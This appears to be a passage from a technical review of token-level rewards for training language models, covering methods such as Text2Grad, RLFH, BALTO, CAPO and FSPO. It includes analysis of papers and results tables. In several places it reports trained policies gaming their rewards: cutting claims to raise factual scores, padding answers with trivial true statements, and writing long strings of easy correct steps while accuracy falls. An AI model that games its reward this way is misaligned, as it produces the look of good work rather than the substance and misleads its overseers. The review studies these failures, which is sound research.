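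Each step took 0.49 minutes with Text2Grad and 0.44 with PPO, an overhead of about 11%. If the peaks are taken at face value, Text2Grad still reached its peak in about 14% less time than PPO. The overhead was similar on the other two datasets, at 9% and 11%, far below the 2.3-fold increase with RELC. Wang and colleagues attribute Text2Grad's overhead to one extra pass through the reward model per answer. In that pass, the critic writes a paragraph and two lists one token at a time, which is normally much slower than computing a single score. The small overhead therefore suggests that other parts of each training step took most of the time.

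Annotation was cheap as well. GPT-4o's marks for all three datasets cost $72.65, or less than half a cent per example.

### The claim that early errors get 2.8 times more weight

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for faster learning. They compare marks left in place with the same marks added up into one score at the end, and hold the value model's forecasts constant. Take a mark at position $k$ in a text of $T$ tokens. Its weight in the advantage of an earlier token $t$ is $(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}$ if it stays in place and $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}$ if it moves to the end. The ratio is:

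$$\frac{(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}}{(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}} = (\gamma\lambda)^{-(T-k)}$$

With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$ and a mark 20 tokens before the end, this is $0.95^{-20}$, or about 2.8. The paper concludes that local feedback is nearly three times more effective for early credit assignment.

The arithmetic is right, but the ratio of 2.8 for local marks applies only at 20 tokens from the end. It is 1.3 at 5 tokens and about 169 at 100. If $\gamma\lambda = 1$, the ratio is 1 at every distance, so the effect disappears.

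The 0.95 could also be $\lambda$ rather than $\gamma$, the discount on rewards. Wang and colleagues don't list either among their training settings, but NVIDIA sets $\gamma$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.95 in a sample PPO configuration. With those settings, distant rewards keep their full size, and PPO relies on the value model's forecasts to pass their effect back to earlier tokens. Holding the forecasts constant removes this effect. The factor is therefore better evidence of how much PPO with a single score depends on its value model, which is a weakness when that model is poor.

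A larger weight doesn't necessarily improve credit assignment. In the novel summary, increasing the penalty for "finding a good editor" also increases the penalty for "200 page unpublished novel".

The derivation also leaves out the benefit that doesn't depend on discounting, which is that local marks don't penalize later words for an earlier mistake. A real score for the whole text would penalize those words, but the paper's formula for the single score doesn't, because it counts only the marks from the current token onwards.

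### What the reasoning adds

To test the value of the written critique, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o list phrases without reasoning or explaining first, and trained another critic on those lists. With this critic, the policy's average score on code fell from 66.1 to 59.2, below both PPO's 62.5 and the policy's own 61.1 before any RL. The drop on summaries was smaller, and the policy still beat PPO.

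The reason may be that, without reasoning, the critic's few extra correct marks didn't make up for its many extra false ones. On faulty code, removing reasoning raised recall from 0.71 to 0.78 but lowered precision from 0.84 to 0.75. For every 100 tokens that GPT-4o marked as faulty, the critic found 78 instead of 71, but its false marks rose from about 14 to 26. Open questions show the same pattern, with false marks roughly doubling.

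GPT-4o's own marks probably got worse without reasoning too. As the judge, GPT-4o preferred the marks made with reasoning in 72% of code examples, 62% of summaries and 53% of open questions. Part of the drop may therefore come from poorer training data, but comparing the critic with GPT-4o can't show this.

### Fewer labels, evenly weighted

The remaining tests change which tokens get a reward and how large it is. All use the summary dataset.

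| Reward | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No RL | 0.195 | 0.032 |
| PPO with one score | 0.262 | 0.075 |
| Label for each token | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| Phrases, more weight on nouns and verbs | 0.237 | 0.059 |
| Phrases, weight falling from start to end | 0.253 | 0.068 |
| Phrases from human feedback, equal weight | 0.286 | 0.091 |
| Phrases from GPT-4o, equal weight | 0.291 | 0.094 |

Labelling each token separately gave about 70% of the tokens a reward, compared with about 30% when GPT-4o chose phrases. After RL with the per-token labels, ROUGE-L was almost unchanged and BLEU was lower. Wang and colleagues found that most of the extra labels fell on verbs and function words such as "the" and "of". It usually makes no sense to call "the" good or bad, so labels like these add noise to the returns of all the words before them. Labelling each token separately also used six to eight times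 as many tokens for annotation.

This is good evidence against labelling everything, but it doesn't separate the effects of coverage and precision, because the token-by-token labels were both more numerous and less meaningful. Randomly deleting half of GPT-4o's phrases would reduce coverage without making the remaining marks less accurate. If the policy then learned more slowly, that would show that more coverage helps as long as the marks are good.

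More surprisingly, the two unequal weightings did worse than ordinary PPO. For "finding a good editor", equal weighting gives −1 to all four words. The word-class version gives −1 to "finding" and "editor" and −0.2 to "a" and "good", on the theory that nouns and verbs carry most of the meaning. That fails for a phrase such as "not approved", where the error may be "not". The falling version gives −1, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.1, on the theory that an early wrong word causes later errors. This resembles the advice from translation to penalise "dis" rather than "guise", but a critic that quotes whole phrases often starts the quote before the wrong word.

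Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to errors in classifying words and the second to noisier advantages. Both versions also make the rewards smaller. With falling weights, a phrase's total reward is 55% of what equal weights would give, while the drift penalty starts at the same strength. The program adjusts that penalty during training, which may make up for some of the difference. Rescaling the falling weights so that each phrase had the same total as with equal weights would show whether their shape was the problem.

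SLF5K includes comments that people wrote about the summaries, and marks based on those comments worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's. This suggests that the gain over PPO didn't depend on GPT-4o's judgement, at least for summaries. The difference of 0.005 in ROUGE-L is too small to support the paper's suggestion that GPT-4o's reasoning makes marks more precise than human annotation does.

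## False claims in answers based on documents

When the policy answers a question from documents supplied with it, a critic can compare each claim with the text. This leaves less room for opinion than the critic's task in Text2Grad, which was to decide which phrases of a summary were poor. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a claim that the documents contradict or don't support.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, measured how common false claims are in answers to financial questions, using the FinLLM-Eval dataset and the language model Qwen3-8B. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated. But when the model wrote eight answers to each question, 94.7% of these groups of eight contained at least one faulty answer.

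If 2.77% of the tokens in a 400-token answer are wrong, a single low score for the whole answer penalises about 389 correct tokens as much as the 11 wrong ones. Scoring answers 1 or 0 also gives GRPO nothing to learn from when all eight answers in a group contain an error, because they all score 0. Groups with at least five faulty answers accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations, so most errors occur where GRPO has at most three good answers for comparison.

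### A policy that checks its own facts

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents RLFH, an early system that turned fact checks into token rewards. The policy answers from memory and then acts as its own critic. It splits its answer into sentences and each sentence into atomic facts, which each state a single piece of information. It then retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses them to label each fact as correct, hedged but correct, vague, hedged but wrong, or wrong. It also rates how informative each fact is, from 1 to 5.

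The reward for truthfulness is:

$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(k_{\text{truth}})\,|g(k_{\text{info}})|$$

Here $f$ turns the truth label into a positive or negative number, $g$ does the same for the informativeness rating, and $\alpha$ is a weight. An important false claim therefore receives a larger penalty than a trivial one. Each sentence also receives an informativeness reward that grows with the logarithm of its facts' combined ratings, so each extra fact adds less than the one before.

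The program puts the truthfulness reward on the token where the statement ends. In "1911 was the year of Turing's birth", the year should be 1912, but the penalty goes on "birth". PPO's returns carry the penalty back to every earlier token, including "1911".

Wen and colleagues also tested the same feedback at coarser levels, the comparison missing from Text2Grad. The table gives FactScore, the average share of an answer's statements that are true, over three test sets. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the answers.

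| Where the reward goes | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No RL | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| One value for the whole answer | 0.647 | 0.651 |
| End of each sentence | 0.669 | 0.655 |
| End of each statement | 0.686 | 0.668 |

Putting all the feedback into one value achieved only 0.008 of the 0.047 gain for Llama and 0.013 of the 0.030 gain for Qwen. Where the rewards were placed evidently mattered, although there was no control with evenly spread rewards.

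A policy can also raise its FactScore by making fewer claims. After training, Qwen's biographies averaged 17.5 true statements, down from 20.9, and 15.5 false ones, down from 23.1. Qwen answered 59% of the biography prompts, down from 73%. Llama did better on HotpotQA, the question set used for training. Its true statements rose from 4.6 to 6.2 per answer, and its false ones fell slightly.

Llama lost much more content when a fixed copy of Qwen2.5 judged its answers during training. Its FactScore of 0.679 was almost as high as when it judged itself, but its biographies had only 6.8 true statements instead of 17.3. However, Wen and colleagues warn that a model judging its own answers could make an error and then approve it.

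### From a false claim to a few wrong tokens

In BALTO, the documents are part of the prompt, so the policy learns to stick to its sources rather than recall facts. The critic is a separate, larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In one reply, it lists the factual claims in the answer, compares each with the documents, and gives a verdict on each. For a false claim, it also quotes the smallest piece of text responsible for the error.

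The program matches this quotation to tokens by character position, as Text2Grad does, or marks the whole claim if it can't isolate the error. It then writes an advantage directly on each token:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is part of an error} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it is part of a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$N^-$ is the number of wrong tokens in the answer and $N^+$ the number of tokens in supported claims.

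The paper's example is the claim that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", in which only the figure is wrong. Suppose the tokenizer splits "11.4%" into five tokens, and the rest of the answer has 50 tokens in supported claims:

| Part of the answer | Tokens | Advantage per token | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "11.4%" | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Supported claims elsewhere | 50 | +0.1 | +5 |
| The rest of the false claim, and text outside any claim | any number | 0 | 0 |

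The program divides this answer's update by 55, the number of tokens with a nonzero advantage, and averages over the eight answers in the group.

The balance removes the reward for padding. If the policy adds another 50 supported tokens, each supported token's advantage falls to +0.05 and their total stays at +5. An answer with no errors gets 0 on every token, however long it is.

This also means that a fully correct answer gives the policy no training signal, although the same sentences would be rewarded if the answer also contained a wrong figure. If every claim is false, the answer gets only penalties. If an answer has 20 wrong tokens and 5 supported ones, each supported token gets +4. The paper's statement that advantages always stay between −1 and 1 therefore depends on errors being rare.

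The policy has a separate set of probabilities at each position, so Li and colleagues are speaking loosely when they describe the balance as moving probability from false content to supported content. Making "11.4%" less likely after "declined by" makes the other continuations there more likely on average, including other wrong figures. The rewards on supported claims act at other positions, and can help at this one only if the policy learns something general from them, such as copying figures from the documents.

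### When the balanced update is less noisy

Li and colleagues prove that BALTO's update can have a lower variance than GRPO's. Let $g_t$ be the direction that makes token $t$ more likely. For one answer of $T$ tokens, GRPO's update is $A\sum_t g_t$, where $A$ is the whole answer's advantage, and BALTO's is $\sum_t A_t\, g_t$. The theorem assumes that GRPO scores an answer 1 if it is free of hallucinations and 0 otherwise. It also makes two assumptions about the noise, for a given length, score and set of token labels:

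- The covariance of $g_i$ and $g_j$ is $\rho_{ij}\Sigma$. All tokens share the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and a single number $\rho_{ij}$ describes how strongly two tokens' noise is correlated.
- The average of $\rho_{ij}$ over all pairs of different tokens is not negative.

If $\sigma^2$ is the trace of $\Sigma$, the total variance of one token's direction, then:

$$V_{\text{GRPO}} \ge T\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{BALTO}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big]\,\sigma^2$$

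The absolute values of BALTO's advantages sum to $2N^-$, with $N^-$ from the wrong tokens and $N^-$ from the supported ones. Its variance therefore can't exceed $(2N^-)^2\sigma^2$, even if all the noise points the same way. GRPO gives all $T$ tokens the same weight, and the square of that weight averages 1, so its variance is at least $T\sigma^2$ when correlations don't cancel the noise. Under that condition, BALTO has the lower variance whenever $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2] < T$.

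In a 400-token answer, the condition requires fewer than 10 wrong tokens, but the average rate of 2.77% gives about 11. At that rate, the condition fails for any answer longer than about 325 tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of wrong tokens isn't enough. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and BALTO may do far better than its bound. If the noise on different tokens were unrelated, the revenue example would have a variance of $5.5\sigma^2$, compared with the bound of $100\sigma^2$.

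The proof also leaves out clipping, division by length, and the variation between answers with different labels. Division by length works against BALTO, because BALTO divides by the number of tokens in its two nonzero groups, which is usually smaller than $T$.

Lower variance isn't always an improvement. Multiplying an update by 0.1 cuts its variance by 99%, but it also shrinks the useful part of the update. For the same reason, smaller gradient norms (the overall sizes of the updates) aren't necessarily better. On RAGTruth, one of the paper's test sets, the norms averaged 0.020 for BALTO and between 0.145 and 0.214 for methods that score the whole answer. BALTO's norms also varied less from step to step, as one would expect from smaller updates.

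A second theorem covers the beginning and end of training. Early on, when almost every answer contains an error, GRPO's average update shrinks towards zero, while BALTO still has errors to penalise. Near the end, GRPO's penalty on a rare bad answer grows without limit, according to the paper, but with groups of eight the largest possible penalty is about 2.6.

### Results against GRPO and FSPO

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on three datasets. ConFiQA's documents contradict well-known facts, which tests whether the policy follows the document. RAGTruth covers several kinds of document-based tasks, and FinLLM-Eval covers finance.

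The experiments compared BALTO with FSPO and two versions of GRPO. One version of GRPO rewards an answer with 1 if it has no hallucinations and 0 otherwise, and the other uses the share of claims that are supported. FSPO reverses GRPO's advantage on claims where that advantage conflicts with the critic's verdict. All four methods used the same critic.

The main measure, Q-Score, is faithfulness multiplied by informativeness. Faithfulness is the percentage of answers with no false claims. Informativeness is the percentage of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question.

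| Q-Score | ConFiQA, 8B | RAGTruth, 8B | FinLLM-Eval, 8B | ConFiQA, 4B | RAGTruth, 4B | FinLLM-Eval, 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 68.2 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 80.3 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| GRPO, 1 or 0 | 86.8 | 49.9 | 35.3 | 94.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| GRPO, share of claims | 90.0 | 67.9 | 46.9 | 81.7 | 47.4 | 34.1 |
| FSPO | 92.2 | 62.1 | 48.7 | 94.4 | 50.0 | 33.2 |
| BALTO | 93.8 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 95.2 | 53.3 | 37.3 |

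BALTO beats the other training methods in every column, usually by a few points. With the 8B model on RAGTruth, its advantage over GRPO with the share of claims comes from faithfulness (98.4% compared with 92.0%), and its answers are slightly less informative. On FinLLM-Eval, the two methods are almost equally faithful, and BALTO's answers are more informative. BALTO also has the highest Q-Scores with Llama 3.1 8B, though it leads by only 1.1 points on FinLLM-Eval.

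BALTO also became faithful in fewer training steps. GRPO with the share of claims as its reward already requires the critic to check every claim. Having the critic quote the errors as well added 3% to the checking time, or an estimated 1% to the time for a training step. The timing test used only 15 samples, but such a small increase is plausible because the critic has already found the errors it needs to quote.

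### Why the supported words need a reward

Li and colleagues then changed one part of BALTO at a time. These results are for the 8B model on FinLLM-Eval:

| Version | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced, as proposed | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Penalties only | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| +0.3 on every supported token | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| +1 on every supported token | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
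| Half the balanced reward | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Twice the balanced reward | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |

With penalties only, the policy made fewer claims, but more of its answers contained errors. This is possibly because a penalty on "11.4%" doesn't indicate which figure to write instead, while a reward on supported claims reinforces whatever the policy did to get them right.

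Fixed rewards had the opposite problem. In the revenue example, +0.3 on each of 50 supported tokens adds up to +15, against −5 for the error. The policy made more claims but barely became more faithful. Neither this imbalance nor the paper explains why +0.3 did worse than +1 on both measures.

Li and colleagues treat the fixed rewards as a test of RLFH's design, but the test is only partial because RLFH used PPO, weighted facts by importance and gave diminishing rewards for extra information.

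Penalising whole claims instead of only the wrong words lowered Q-Score from 53.6 to 38.6, with the same critic and verdicts. This is fairly direct evidence that marking only the wrong words helps, although the size of the updates also changed. If the revenue claim has 12 tokens, marking all of them raises $N^-$ from 5 to 12 and the reward on each supported token from 0.1 to 0.24. Randomly marking correct words as wrong did even more damage, so the critic's accuracy matters.

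To measure that accuracy, people checked 90 samples. The critic found 88.8% of the factual claims and caught 92.4% of the claims that really were false. When it called a claim false, it was right 81.3% of the time. The other claims it called false were actually supported, and these wrong verdicts are its main weakness. Within the false claims it correctly identified, it marked 89.8% of the wrong tokens, and 94.6% of the tokens it marked were wrong. If misses in finding claims, judging them and marking tokens are independent, about 74% of wrong tokens are penalized.

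### Do the answers still say as much?

Li and colleagues' Q-Scores for the 4B model cast doubt on their claim that BALTO reduces hallucinations without making answers overly cautious. BALTO scored 53.3 on RAGTruth, compared with 62.2 for the untrained model, and 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval, compared with 57.1. Every other training method also scored below the untrained model on both datasets.

Part of the drop arises because the measure compares the untrained model's answers with themselves, which makes its informativeness 100% by definition. If the model wrote a second answer to each question, some would have fewer claims than the first. By symmetry, its informativeness would then be between 50% and 100%, and its Q-Score on FinLLM-Eval between about 29 and 57. BALTO's 37.3 is within that range, so it's unclear whether the Q-Score really got worse.

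But BALTO's informativeness on that dataset was 42.1%, lower than chance variation between two answers would normally produce. The trained 4B model made fewer claims in most cases. On RAGTruth, its informativeness was 56.7%, which could be consistent with no loss.

An answer with fewer claims may be better if the missing ones were false, but the informativeness measure counts every claim in the untrained model's answer, right or wrong. If that answer has nine true claims and one false one, a policy that drops only the false one scores 0, while a policy that writes ten trivial true claims scores 1. Counting only supported claims that help answer the question would be a better test.

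The faithfulness scores have a different weakness because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was both the critic during training and the judge in the final tests. Comparisons of BALTO with GRPO and FSPO are still reasonably fair, since all three methods trained against this critic, but the gains over the untrained model are probably inflated. On RAGTruth, the 8B model trained with BALTO scored 98.4%, above the 96.3% of Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model that hadn't trained against this judge.

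Three other results don't depend on the training critic:

- On ConFiQA, a program checked whether the answer matched the document. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 80.2% with BALTO, while FSPO lowered it to 66.4%. The 4B model gained less than 2 points.
- On MT-RAG, another document-based benchmark, ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers rose from 23.6 to 28.4, compared with 26.3 for GRPO.
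- DeepSeek-v3.2 compared pairs of answers on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The rival method won less than half the time in 11 of 12 comparisons with BALTO. The exception was GRPO with the share of claims, which won 57.7% with the 4B model on FinLLM-Eval.

The formula for the last result appears to count ties as non-wins for the rival, so a figure like FSPO's 46.6% with the 8B model on FinLLM-Eval may not mean that BALTO was better. The paper gives no such comparison with the untrained model, though that comparison would have been the most useful for judging whether the 4B model's shorter answers were an improvement.

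### Other attempts to keep the content

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that many earlier methods trained for factual accuracy by optimising the share of true claims ended up with shorter, less detailed answers.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested two rewards meant to keep answers from losing detail. The first was given when a judge rated an answer more informative than the original model's. It failed to restore detail, perhaps because the original answers had so many errors that the judge rated the shorter ones higher anyway. The second was based on the number of claims relative to the original answer, and it made answers longer but less accurate. The paper leaves the choice between detail and accuracy to the developer.

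If the penalty is the share of claims that are false, a model can lower it by adding trivial true claims. An answer with one false claim in ten is penalized 0.1, and adding ten trivial true claims cuts the penalty to 0.05. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, weights claims so that redundant ones count for less, and adjusts the strength of the penalty according to how well the answer does its medical task.

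Padding can also appear in the reasoning before the answer. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a small detector, HHEM-2.1, to check each reasoning sentence against the document. If the final answer is right, a supported sentence gets +1 and an unsupported one gets −1. A policy could collect these rewards by writing supported sentences that add nothing, so they also penalise sentences with little new information.

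Their smallest DeepSeek model gave faithful answers 66.2% of the time before training and 79.8% after, and its answers' overlap with the correct ones rose from 44.9 to 62.3. With GRPO, faithfulness rose almost as much, to 77.3%, but the answers became less useful, with overlap falling to 38.7. Their method also rewrites faulty reasoning from the point of the error, so the error marks may not account for all of the improvement.

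*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about all these gains. It reproduced five methods for training models to be more factual and compared them on one base model, Llama 3.1 8B. None significantly beat the untrained model overall, and the choice of judge and of evidence source changed the scores more than any method did. One method rewarded supported claims even when they were irrelevant to the prompt, and 36% of its biographies contained such claims. BALTO's informativeness measure can also reward supported but irrelevant claims.

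Amatya and colleagues didn't test BALTO or RLFH, and they trained some methods for much less time than the original papers did. Their results therefore don't show that BALTO fails, but BALTO's own results would be much more convincing if a similar test with a different judge confirmed them.

### Reading errors from inside the model

Checking every claim with a large critic takes a lot of compute, especially if the critic has to search the web. A probe is a small network that makes predictions from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. If the activations indicate that a claim is doubtful, a probe can detect this with very little compute.

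In *Features as Rewards*, a 2026 paper from the company Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues trained probes on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which answered long factual questions from memory. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates the chance that each is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training labels by checking claims with web search.

When a probe flags a claim, the policy gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retraction or correction, and RL trains the policy on that score rather than penalising the false words directly. The policy therefore learns to repair errors that have already been located, and any improvement in its ordinary answers is a side effect.

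The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but this figure covers the whole system:

- 10 points come from the trained policy making fewer errors without help.
- 35 points come from inserting corrections while the policy is still writing, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points come from the corrections themselves.

A developer who used the trained policy without the probes would keep only the first part. The policy's answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. Gemini also did the final checking, using much the same procedure that produced the probes' labels, so these results have the same problem with the judge as BALTO's.

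Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. A system like BALTO would save less, because its critic reads documents already in the prompt and doesn't need to search.

The probes were right about 85% of the time when they flagged a claim, but they found only 56% of the false claims. BALTO's critic was about as precise and found a far larger share of the false claims, though it had the easier task of comparing claims with a supplied document. When Gemma rated its own possible corrections in writing from 1 to 10, it chose successful ones almost 15 percentage points less often than the probes did. A self-judging system like RLFH may therefore miss errors that probes could detect in its activations.

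*CORTEX* (2026) comes closer to providing a token-level reward. It trains a small classifier on a model's internal representations to score each token of a document-based answer from 0 to 1 for being hallucinated. A developer could turn those scores into penalties without matching quotations to tokens, although *CORTEX* itself is a detector. It also smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label, as they do in human annotations. This might be a disadvantage for training, because BALTO did much better when its penalty covered only "11.4%" than when it covered the whole claim.

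## Wrong steps in mathematical reasoning

A program can check the final answer to a maths problem without any critic, so the policy already has a reliable reward for the solution as a whole. That reward doesn't show where a long solution went wrong.

Suppose a shop takes 25% off an £80 coat and then adds 10% tax. The customer pays £66, but the policy writes:

> 1. First find the sale price, then add the tax.
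> 2. 25% of £80 is £25, so the sale price is £55.
> 3. Adding 10% tax gives £60.50.

The mistake is in step 2, since 25% of £80 is £20. Step 3 is harder to label. Its arithmetic is correct, since £55 plus 10% tax is £60.50, but the £55 is wrong, so the customer doesn't pay £60.50. A critic that compares every figure with the right solution will mark steps 2 and 3, while one that judges each step given the steps before it will mark only step 2. If a 30-step solution goes wrong in its second step, the first critic could mark 29 steps and the second just one. Penalising the other 28 steps would discourage the policy from reasoning correctly.

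A right answer doesn't guarantee right steps either. If the policy had written "25% of £80 is £25, so the sale price is £60", its two mistakes would have cancelled out and it would still have reached the right answer, £66.

Zhang coded 42 papers on credit assignment in detail, and 32 of them propose methods that respond to the difficulty of checking intermediate steps.

### One critique for all the steps

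Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, add a prompted critic to GRPO. Their policies have 1 to 7 billion parameters, and their critics are Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, two general-purpose models with no extra training for the task. Each round of training works like this:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers.
2. The program splits each solution into steps at the line breaks and numbers them.
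3. The critic reads the solution alongside a reference solution and decides whether it is correct. If it isn't, the critic lists the numbers of all the wrong steps in one reply.
4. The program lowers the reward of every token in those steps.

The prompt also tells the critic not to call a step wrong just because it uses an earlier wrong result, as the £60.50 step does.

The critic looks for wrong steps only after judging a solution incorrect, so it may miss errors in solutions that reach the right answer by luck. For example, a solution that makes two mistakes but still reaches the correct answer of £66 loses reward only if the critic treats solutions with bad reasoning as incorrect.

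The reward for token $t$ is:

$$R_t = W_{\text{whole}}\, r_v - W_{\text{process}}\, m_t$$

Here $r_v$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in a wrong step and 0 for all others. Xie and colleagues set $W_{\text{whole}}$ to 2 and $W_{\text{process}}$ to 1, so a wrong step in a solution with the right answer gets a higher reward (+1) than a correct step in a solution with the wrong answer (0).

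The program subtracts the group's average token reward from each token's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It uses the result directly as that token's advantage, so the penalty on step 2 doesn't spread back to step 1.

Take a group of three solutions to the coat problem, with ten tokens in every step:

| Solution | Reward, steps 1 and 3 | Reward, step 2 | Advantage, steps 1 and 3 | Advantage, step 2 |
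| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £66, all steps correct | +2 | +2 | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| £66, step 2 wrong | +2 | +1 | +0.81 | −0.10 |
| £60.50, step 2 wrong | 0 | −1 | −1.01 | −1.92 |

Plain GRPO would give every token in the first two solutions +0.71 and every token in the third −1.41. Under Xie and colleagues' method, the correct steps in the third solution still get about half the penalty of the wrong step, so their claim that the method prevents unfair penalties on the correct parts of a solution is only partly true.

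The critic matters more when every solution in a group fails, because plain GRPO then gets no learning signal. If all three solutions were like the one in the last row, CAPO would give +0.71 to steps 1 and 3 and −1.41 to step 2. But the model would also learn to write more steps that are correct but don't help solve the problem.

### Four critiques and a vote

A critic's replies vary from one sample to the next, so Xie and colleagues collect four critiques of each solution and combine them. Under the intersection rule, a step counts as wrong only if all four critiques list it, while under the majority rule two are enough.

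Suppose a single critique finds 80% of the wrong steps and also marks 10% of the correct ones. If the four critiques made their mistakes independently, the rules would compare as follows:

| Rule | Wrong steps marked | Correct steps marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One critique | 80% | 10% |
| At least two of four | 97% | 5% |
| All four | 41% | 0.01% |

In reality, all four critiques come from the same model and the same prompt, so they will share many mistakes that voting can't remove.

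Intersection worked better for the two smallest policies and the majority rule for the two larger ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that, for larger policies, intersection lets one bad critique discourage a valid but unusual step. That seems backwards, because under intersection one bad critique can't penalise a step on its own. A simpler explanation is that intersection misses too many real errors.

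The critic writes four critiques of each of 16 solutions, or 64 replies per problem. It is also about ten times the size of the 7-billion-parameter policy. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but don't give training times.

### CAPO's results against GRPO

The table shows average accuracy on three or four maths benchmarks. "Whole-solution judge" is GRPO with an extra reward from a large model that judges the complete solution.

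| Policy | Fine-tuning only | GRPO | GRPO, whole-solution judge | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, intersection | CAPO, majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 1B | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 18.4 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

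The whole-solution judge is a useful control that the RELC and Text2Grad experiments lacked. It gives the policy a large model's verdict without locating the errors, and it barely changed the results. This suggests CAPO's gain comes at least partly from the locations. However, a yes-or-no verdict mostly repeats the answer check, while CAPO's marks also reflect how much of a solution is wrong. Moving the same number of marks to random steps would be a stricter test.

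The largest policy's average gain of 3.6 points is less reliable than it looks, because half of it comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 questions. Accuracy there rose from 3.6% to 10.8%, or by about two questions. The policy also gained 3.5 to 3.8 points on two larger benchmarks but did not improve on AMC 2023, another competition.

The GRPO baseline may also be weak. It left both Qwen models no better than before RL, even though Xie and colleagues say they trained every model to convergence. Their learning rate for the 7B model was 2 × 10⁻⁸. *Stop Summation* used a rate 50 times higher to train Qwen2.5-7B on answer rewards alone, and the model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 43.8. The setups differ in other ways, but GRPO might have closed some of the gap to CAPO with better settings.

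Xie and colleagues argue that the reference solution makes the critic more reliable, because the critic then only has to find where the policy went wrong. But removing the reference lowered the maths average only from 33.1 to 32.4, which is encouraging for problems without a written solution, at least when the critic is much stronger than the policy.

The size of the penalty mattered more. With the 1.5B policy, accuracy over three maths benchmarks averaged 30.2 at a penalty of 1, 29.5 at 2 and 26.2 at 5, compared with 28.8 for GRPO. At 5, the policy learned to write long series of simple, correct steps instead of solving the problem. Its solutions grew longer and its average reward per token rose, while its accuracy fell.

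### Checking each step against documents

FSPO, which BALTO outperformed on document-based answers, also starts from GRPO. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, designed it after finding that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. On one test of distinguishing correct answers from hallucinated ones, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8% and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Li and Ng read 200 cases that only V3 got right and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

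FSPO treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step. HHEM-2.1, the detector that Nie and colleagues also used, compares it with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question and returns +1 if they support the sentence, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The answer's reward is 1 or 0 for the final answer plus the average of these verdicts. GRPO turns the reward into a single advantage $A$, and FSPO then adjusts it for each token:

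$$\hat{A}_t = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{if the passages support the sentence} \\ -|A| & \text{if they contradict it} \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer has an advantage of −1.2. Its supported sentences get +1.2, and everything else gets −1.2, including neutral remarks such as "Wait".

The rule corrects the sign of each sentence's update but takes its size from the whole answer's advantage, $A$. A supported sentence gets +2 in an answer with an advantage of −2 but only +0.2 in one with an advantage of −0.2, so supported sentences get the largest rewards in the worst answers. If $A$ is zero, a contradicted sentence gets no penalty, so Li and Ng are wrong to claim that any supported or contradicted sentence produces a nonzero update.

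On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, FSPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 35.7% to 75.5%. The step checks applied only to 2,000 training questions that came with Wikipedia passages, while the 8,000 maths problems used an ordinary answer reward. In *Stop Summation*, the same model reached 75.6% after training on answer rewards alone, with about 8,000 problems from the same collection. Most of FSPO's maths gain therefore probably comes from ordinary RL, although Li and Ng's training curves show FSPO ahead of GRPO on the same mixture of data.

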